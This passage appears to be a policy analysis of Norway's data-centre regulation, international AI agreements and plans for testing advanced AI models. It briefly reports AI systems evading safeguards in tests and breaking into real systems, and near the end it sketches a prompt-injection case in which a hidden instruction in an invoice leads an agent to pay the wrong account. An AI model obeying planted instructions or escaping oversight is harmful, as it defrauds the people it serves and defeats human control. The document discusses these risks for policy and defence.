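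Construction is continuing at the Narvik data centre, where the contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings with a total of 100 MW, due to be finished in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft have set up a joint company to run the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Microsoft has backed away from two other Nscale deals this autumn, but these concerned a delayed centre in Britain and an option to expand in Texas (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

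Narvik will get its data centre, and the main customer will be an American company that the Norwegian government didn't choose. The state has little say in this because it attached no conditions about customers. The companies promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and it would be up to them to provide it. The university agreement is a more definite gain, but it is worth 100 million kroner (roughly $10 million) over ten years, which is very little compared with Microsoft's first contract.

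### How much power the centres use

Norwegian data centres used 2.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 1.4 TWh in the first half of 2025, according to NVE, the state's energy directorate. NVE thinks consumption could reach 6 TWh in 2030 but stresses that this is uncertain. Tung gave these figures in a letter printed by Stortinget. *Data Centre Regulation*, by the law firm SANDS, gives 1.64 TWh for 2024 and 2.79 TWh for 2025. The 2025 figure is consistent with NVE's half-year figure, but the 2024 figure is lower than NVE's and so implies growth of 70 per cent in 2025 instead of about a third.

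Other forecasts for 2030 range from 4 TWh (the state-owned grid operator Statnett) to 9 TWh (the consultancy Thema). Nine TWh would be around six per cent of national consumption, according to the Norwegian Board of Technology. The certification company DNV expects 13 TWh in 2035.

Besides consuming power, data centre projects reserve grid capacity, which blocks others from using it even before the centres are built. In December 2025, data centres had reserved 3,363 MW, and mature projects for another 4,465 MW were in the queue. By November 2026, reservations had grown to 4,200 MW and the queue to 9,100 MW, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). Only 800 MW was connected and running. For comparison, Norway's peak electricity demand is a little over 25,000 MW.

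Many of the projects in this queue are unlikely to be built. Tung said that several companies seemed to be applying in many places at once, and DNV expects only about 12 per cent of the projects that have asked for grid access to go ahead in the next ten years. Even so, factories behind them in the queue that need power now still have to wait.

### Jobs and national control

Tung's letter also contains the government's most detailed case for data centres. Members of the industry association Norsk Datasenterindustri employed 730 full-time equivalents in September 2024, and suppliers had contributed 3,686 to their projects. One centre outside Stavanger had supported about 1,600 person-years of work since 2011, but about 980 of those were in construction. In 2024, 80 people worked there permanently.

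The research foundation Fafo similarly found that large data centres had the fewest jobs per megawatt. Two of the largest centres for which it had figures each had between 80 and 220 full-time equivalents tied to their operation, including customers' and suppliers' staff (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). A hundred steady jobs and the tax income can still matter a great deal to a small municipality that is losing people. But jobs and tax income are a weak argument for giving data centres scarce electricity, especially the AI centres that need the most power.

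The argument about national control is better. Norwegian authorities can inspect a centre in Norway and apply Norwegian security and privacy law to it, and hospitals, banks and the tax administration need data centres. Tung warned that if Norway and Europe didn't build the capacity, it would end up in countries with other laws and security interests. This is a good reason to have enough centres to run the country's essential services. It is much less useful for deciding how many more Norway needs, or for judging a centre that mostly serves foreign customers. For example, Norwegian authorities may be able to inspect the building in Narvik, but that doesn't give Norwegian hospitals access to its chips.

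Growth in data centres could also raise the power price for other users by 5 to 11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035, according to calculations Menon Economics made for the government, as Teige reports. A household that uses 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year would then pay 750 to 1,650 kroner more. Menon assumed that power production stayed the same, so the effect will be smaller if Norway increases production.

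### The Storting votes down licensing

SV proposed in late 2025 that data centres should need a national licence, with requirements for social benefit, openness about owners and customers, and use of waste heat. Tung argued that a licence would make conditions less predictable for investors, upset the division of labour between the state and the municipalities, and might conflict with the free movement of goods and services in the EEA. She also said that social benefit had no legal definition, and that publishing a centre's customers could make it a target for spies or saboteurs. She thought any shortage of power or grid capacity should be addressed through energy policy, not by shutting out one group of customers.

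On 12 March 2026 the Storting agreed with her on licensing but passed two resolutions. In the first, it asked the government to assess the social benefit of different kinds of data centres and their effects on jobs, value creation, preparedness, security and the power system, and report back, but set no deadline. In the second, it asked for a proposal to ban new data centres for cryptocurrency. Høyre, SV, the Centre Party, Rødt and the Greens had wanted the government to at least study a licensing system by the end of 2026, but Labour, the Progress Party and the Liberals opposed this. Licensing was unlikely in the near term, according to BAHR's *Norway and Data centres*.

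The Storting had already asked the government to study a ban on cryptocurrency mining in time for the 2025 budget, but the government missed that deadline. BAHR noted that a ban would also need to define what it covers, because a data centre can mine cryptocurrency on the side. This is a real difficulty, since Nkom's register lists eight centres where mining uses between 30 and 100 per cent of the power. The digitalisation ministry also can't decide the matter alone, because the government planned to use the planning act, for which the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development is responsible.

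### The November plan

The government changed its mind eight months after the vote. On 9 November 2026, Micaelsen and the energy minister, Terje Aasland, presented a plan for "controlled growth". The government aimed to introduce licences that would set conditions for building and running data centres, according to the press release, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026). The licences would also cover existing centres, with transitional rules. Cryptocurrency centres would probably not get a licence. Aasland said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to meet demand from everyone who wanted to build, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

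*VI må stille krav til datasentre*, a summary from the governing party, Arbeiderpartiet, adds that essential services should have priority for power, that large consumers should pay more of the costs they impose on the grid, and that the state might take ownership in especially useful projects.

Since March, the queue had grown quickly, and energy officials had warned of a power shortage within a few years. Skårderud (2026) wrote in *Varsler innstramming i datasenter-politikken* that Micaelsen had been under pressure from Høyre, Rødt, SV and the Centre Party since his first day. Labour also governs in a minority and needed other parties' votes for its budget. The new minister may have mattered less than it seems, because the government was already working on a white paper with stricter rules by the end of September, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil stramme inn regler for datasentre*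 (2026).

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), which advises the Storting and the government, had been working on the same trade-offs. In September 2025 it brought together experts on energy law, power systems, heat, supercomputing and economics, and it planned to publish policy recommendations by summer 2026. The change of policy is hard to credit to the Board, because Tung was already answering proposals for licensing in the Storting in April 2024. The Board's wider influence on AI policy is also hard to trace. It called for a national AI plan in 2018, before the 2020 strategy, but many other countries were writing strategies in those years.

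Micaelsen now faces the problem of definition that Tung raised. He said most people would agree that a centre running health data or tax services is useful and that one mining cryptocurrency is not, but that it was difficult to draw the line between them. The government is considering writing a definition into law, as Denmark has done. Using a single word for all these facilities makes the line harder to draw. Steen, Oppegaard and Thorbjørnsen (2026) point out in *Datasenternæringen i Norge* that the law's current definition of a data centre covers both a small shared server room and a global technology company's largest plants.

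Statnett's part of the plan took effect the same day. It stopped making new grid reservations for data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. According to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026), it also paused applications for technical approval of new facilities. Statnett did this because a large data centre can change its power use so fast that the grid becomes harder to keep stable.

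The pause is only partial, because data centres that already have the approvals they need can still connect. Aasland told the Storting that these could add up to 900 MW before the pause ends. At 70 per cent average use, that is 5.5 TWh a year, nearly as much as NVE expected all Norwegian data centres to use in 2030. Statnett will also keep holding capacity for the data centres at the front of the queue, so a factory behind them won't move up.

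Reynir Johannesson of Norsk Datasenterindustri responded for the industry that the centres would be built in other countries "if this hits negatively", according to Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026). That is probably true of some of them, but it is not obvious that Norway should mind losing centres that would use a lot of power, employ few people and serve customers abroad.

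### The December agreement

Statnett's pause ends by August 2027, but the government planned to present the main principles of the licensing system only that autumn. On 3 December 2026 Labour, Høyre, the Progress Party, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats agreed on a text that addresses this gap. It requires the government to have measures or rules in place before the pause ends to make connections safe and keep growth under control. The five parties hold 140 of the 169 seats (Sævold, 2026, *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*), so the text should pass easily when the Storting votes, provisionally on 11 December.

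Most of the agreement consists of studies for the government to carry out, many of them with deadlines. By August 2027, the government should determine what data centres must do to connect safely and use power flexibly. During 2027, it should also determine how data centres could build or pay for new power production, or free up power elsewhere. From 2028, developers would pay a fee for large unused grid reservations and lose the money if they never built. Requirements for efficient energy use, and for designs that let others use the heat, would apply from the same year. The licensing study and a white paper with a national plan have no deadline beyond "as soon as possible".

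The fee is the easiest of these to defend because it costs a serious developer little but makes it expensive to hold places in several queues at once. Microsoft and Norsk Datasenterindustri support the idea. The power requirement is riskier. Microsoft and the Norwegian developer Bulk Infrastructure warn that new power production takes so long to build that the rule would in practice stop new data centres, but Statkraft, the state's power company, thinks long-term purchase contracts could get new production built.

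The government must also propose rules that give the authorities information about who owns a data centre, who its customers are and what they use the computing power for. This largely addresses Tung's worry about spies, because the information would go to the authorities and not to the public. The parties want to know whether data centres could set aside a share of their computing power for Norwegian interests. Such a rule would have mattered in Narvik, where the state relied on the companies' promise of access.

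## International agreements and the risks of advanced AI

When the ministry published its draft AI law in June 2025, it also proposed that Norway ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Norway signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, along with Britain, the United States, the EU and a few others.

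### The Council of Europe convention

A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join and promises not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification later binds the country to carry the treaty out. In Norway the government ratifies, but the Storting must consent first if the treaty is especially important or requires a change in the law. Norway does not appear to have ratified the AI convention yet. The delay to the Norwegian AI Act has probably delayed ratification too.

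Countries that join the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and they must consider whether to ban some uses. People affected by an important decision must get enough information to contest it, and must have somewhere to complain. If NAV, for example, turned down a benefit claim partly because of an AI system, it would need records showing the claimant what part the system had played. Each country needs independent oversight and must report to the other members, but the convention has no court and no fines, so its effect depends largely on each country's own law.

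The obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a country can either apply the same obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This wide discretion would matter less in Norway once the EU AI Act applies there, because that act also covers private companies.

The convention excludes national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although other human rights law still applies to those activities. The convention does cover ordinary policing, which could be useful if Norway leaves the police and the courts out when it adopts the EU AI Act, though the convention's rules are far less detailed than the Act's.

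The convention does little to address the most capable AI models. It doesn't require developers to let outsiders test a model before release, and it sets no procedure for governments to follow if a developer loses control of one.

### The call from Støre and Stubb

By September 2026 Prime Minister Støre was worried about the risks of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at the American AI company Anthropic, had just warned publicly about the speed of development. Støre told the news agency NTB that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was already discussing the matter with foreign leaders and ready to raise it at the UN General Assembly.

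On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an international call for enhanced control of AI development. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards in tests and broke into real systems. The leaders want AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

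- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

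Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed.

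The call does not include the United States or China, the two governments with the most direct power over the leading developers. The Commission's signature matters more than most of the others because the Commission, unlike Norway, already has enforcement powers over general-purpose models sold in Europe. Under the call, UN members would only explore creating an institution, and "mandatory" testing would need an enforceable law.

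Even if the great powers joined, they might not agree on what human control means. Kabashi (2026), in *Kontrollen over KI handler om statssikkerhet*, argued that they recognise many of the same risks but understand human control very differently. The call doesn't define the term, which probably made signatures easier to collect but leaves the hardest part, agreeing on a definition, to any later negotiation.

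### The Paris declaration and the Nordic-Baltic chair

Norway went further on 9 November, when it signed a declaration in Paris with AI companies. The first list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are among the ten companies on it, but Google and Meta are not.

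The signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also accepted strict safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies' promises include shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power.

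CeSIA has a point, because "strict compliance" with national standards means little in a country that has none, and Norway still has no AI law. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted independent evaluation in writing alongside Norway, and AI Norway could remind them of this when it asks for access to a model.

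The ministry's part in this diplomacy is mainly regional. At a meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, Micaelsen, the minister since September, announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's first priority when it chairs the Nordic and Baltic countries' digital cooperation in 2027. Norway's other priorities are digital security, sovereignty and closer regional digital ties. Norway will also use the year to follow up the September call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministers at the meeting adopted a statement that the region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services.

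Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries were among the first signatories of the call, but Sweden and Lithuania were not. If they haven't joined since, persuading them would be an obvious start. None of the eight is home to a leading AI developer, but Nordic-Baltic cooperation could realistically produce shared tests, shared incident reports and a common position in the UN. A small country gains from all of these because it can't do everything alone.

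### Agreements with Britain, Canada and the United States

On 12 November Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a statement of intent in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists areas in which the two countries will "explore collaboration". The most important for advanced AI is a link between AI Norway and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models. The two bodies are to share good practice on security, testing and evaluation, and exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The two countries' cybersecurity authorities will take part in work that concerns their field.

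The ministers want to explore secure commercial hosting of national computing resources and public services, and trials of new chips from either country. These plans will have to fit with the stricter data centre policy that Micaelsen had presented three days earlier. A British unit called Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI are to find military AI projects that they could develop and test together. Both the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act exempt military AI, so this part of the cooperation has the fewest AI-specific rules.

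The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and everything in it depends on "available resources", so either country could do nothing without breaking it. That is normal for a statement of intent, and a binding treaty would be excessive for sharing test methods. But its value will depend on what the two bodies actually send each other. The statement gives AI Norway no right to see the institute's unpublished results or the models it tests.

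Norway had also agreed a joint statement with Canada in March 2026, half a year before the Støre–Stubb call. Canada has been a closer political ally than Britain on advanced AI, since it was among the first signatories of both the September call and the Paris declaration. Britain was not among the first to sign either, but it has the stronger testing institute. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies. As chair, Britain could bring the United States and China into negotiations, which Norway and Finland can't do, so good relations with London may matter more to Norway than a British signature on either text.

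Norway has also cooperated with the United States on supplies. In May 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative from 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials and to protect sensitive technology. The trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, argued that membership would strengthen both value creation and economic security, according to Regjeringen.no's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Pax Silica does not conflict with the September call, but it has a different aim. It is meant to secure the participating countries' access to chips and materials, and it does not settle how AI models should be tested.

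### The Lysne group

The day after signing the British statement, the ministry appointed a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026) reports that the group has eight members and that its task includes identifying which risks require action now. The scenarios range from biological weapons to AI that escapes human control altogether.

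Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University and director of the research centre SimulaMet, leads the group. He has led government committees on digital vulnerability and on national control of infrastructure, according to Jørgenrud (2026), in *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler*. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler* that the group first met on the day of the announcement and must deliver its advice by 1 March 2027.

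That gives the group 15 weeks, including Christmas. It won't have time for much research of its own, but it can collect what British and other experts already know and consider what it means for Norway. For instance, if AI makes it easier to find holes in software, the group could ask how quickly Norwegian hospitals and power companies can install security updates. Norwegian authorities can act on the answers to questions like this without help from the AI companies.

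The government will use the advice in two documents due in the first half of 2027, the new national AI strategy and a revised national security strategy. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) described the government in October as already working on an AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. It is unclear whether the AI safety strategy will be a separate document or part of the national AI strategy.

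The ministry is short of time too. Between March and June it has to turn the group's advice into policy, finish the AI strategy and, if it keeps to its plan, put the Norwegian AI Act before the Storting. Delaying the strategy would be less harmful than publishing it with only a few paragraphs on security added at the end. The 2020 strategy lasted seven years, and models that could break into other companies' systems did not exist when the government wrote it.

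### The dispute over catastrophic risk

People in the Norwegian debate disagree about which risks should come first and which tools would work, but few object to the September call itself.

Mathias Hauglid, a lawyer at the firm Wikborg Rein, thinks the EU AI Act is the wrong tool for catastrophic risk. He wrote that relying on it is like expecting the rules for New Year's fireworks to protect people from nuclear accidents. His reason, given in *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse* (2026), is that the regulation deals with systems on the market. It exempts research and testing, as well as military and national security uses, where he expects the gravest dangers.

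He is right about the exemptions, and they matter because the AI systems in the incidents behind the September call broke out during testing. But he goes too far in concluding that the regulation has nothing to do with such threats. Under the regulation, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can enforce these duties. The larger gap concerns models that companies use internally and never sell.

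Hauglid sees treaties as the only legal instrument that could help in principle, so he supports what Støre and Stubb are doing. He doesn't expect disarmament, because the size of the risk is too uncertain and the leading countries have too much to gain. For the same reason, he doubts that the United States and China will agree to report much to each other. His more modest proposal is that each state promise to pass a law requiring anyone who experiments with the most powerful AI to have an effective, documented emergency brake. The law would also have to cover the state's own projects, including those close to defence, and independent third parties should supervise them.

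This is a sensible minimum, and a state could accept it without slowing its AI development. But rivals would want proof that the brake works, and states would be least willing to let them into military laboratories. Hauglid himself calls outside supervision of a possible superintelligence one of the big open questions. A brake also works best when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

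Stefano Nichele, a professor at Østfold University College and visiting researcher at SimulaMet, argues in *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn* (2026) that safety measures cannot depend on a few suppliers controlling every model. He welcomes the government's plan for model testing but thinks it covers only the first of three levels, the model itself. The second level is the agent, which is a model with instructions, memory, tools and permission to act. Testing the model alone can't show how the agent will behave. The third level is groups of agents, which may reinforce each other's mistakes or shut others out even when each agent behaves acceptably.

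Suppose a municipality lets an AI agent handle invoices, using a model that has passed its tests. Someone sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to trust a new bank account, and the agent stores the instruction in its memory. A week later it pays the wrong person. The model hasn't changed since the test, so testing it again would probably not reveal the problem. Limiting what the agent may pay without human approval would reduce the damage, whatever the cause. Nichele likewise proposes narrower permissions and stronger control where more harm is possible.

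His third level is harder to turn into a work plan. He wants AI Norway to study how agents interact, with help from economists, lawyers and social scientists, but he admits that some of his ideas are hypotheses. Testing agents in the settings where Norwegian organisations use them seems more urgent, because public bodies are adopting agents now.

In *Har økt kraftig* (2026), Geir Arild Engh-Hellesvik wrote that whether machines will develop consciousness or goals of their own is interesting, but isn't what companies responsible for critical infrastructure should worry about most. His view is closer to Nichele's than it may seem, because Nichele's argument doesn't assume that agents are conscious either. A power company also needs many of the same defences whether the AI attacking it is directed by a criminal or has escaped from a test.

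The government has not chosen between these views. It is continuing with the EU AI Act, seeking international rules for advanced AI and building some testing capacity at home, while urging state bodies to use more AI. Micaelsen said in Copenhagen that "we must understand the risks" and ensure that advanced AI is developed and used safely. Neither he nor Støre has proposed that Norway stop using the leading models in the meantime.

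### What AI Norway can test

The testing plan depends on AI Norway. Its proposed funding for 2027 is 45.1 million kroner, including 30 million for safety and model evaluation. AI Norway would evaluate models, advise on their risks and recommend models for different purposes. Ruud, who runs the company PowerAI, called this a big order for AI Norway. Hans Christian Holte, who is in charge of the work, describes the organisation as small.

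Thirty million kroner (about $3 million) would pay for 20 experts if each costs 1.5 million kroner a year with overheads, leaving nothing for computing power. The British government gave the forerunner of its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, around forty times as much, though that sum covered more than one year. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or roughly 70 million kroner a year. Norway doesn't need to match either, because AI Norway is also supposed to borrow methods, testing tools and assessments from abroad. But AI Norway will compete for staff with Nkom and the other supervisors of the coming AI law, and with companies that can pay more.

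Access to models is a bigger obstacle than money. AI Norway can test any model that the public can use or download. It has no legal right to see a model before release, and the Norwegian AI Act won't give it one, because AI Norway is an adviser, not a supervisor. The British institute gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers. Norway would have to make similar agreements or rely on what the British are willing and allowed to share. Developers have less reason to give early access to a country with five and a half million people and a new testing team.

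AI Norway would therefore do best to leave testing for biological weapons and loss-of-control risks mainly to larger institutes, and concentrate on what foreigners are unlikely to test. This includes how well models handle Norwegian law and both written standards of Norwegian, and how AI agents behave with the permissions Norwegian agencies give them. Ruud makes a similar suggestion. If 20 municipalities are considering similar products, one thorough study of a weakness could spare the other 19 the same work, if they receive it before they buy.

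Even this kind of testing involves judgement. Ruud compares two models. One gives residents clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the local rules, while the other is more cautious and passes more questions to a caseworker. The person responsible for the telephone queue may prefer the first, and the person who has to correct the mistakes may prefer the second. Ruud wants AI Norway to publish how it reaches its recommendations, so that a few employees' preferences don't become national advice.

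He also points to a conflict in the centre's job, which is to get more organisations to use AI while warning them about the risks. He asked whether Micaelsen would count it as a success if ten municipalities took Holte's advice and decided against a purchase. It should count as a success if the product was unsafe, but under the government's adoption targets it would count only as ten fewer public bodies starting to use AI.
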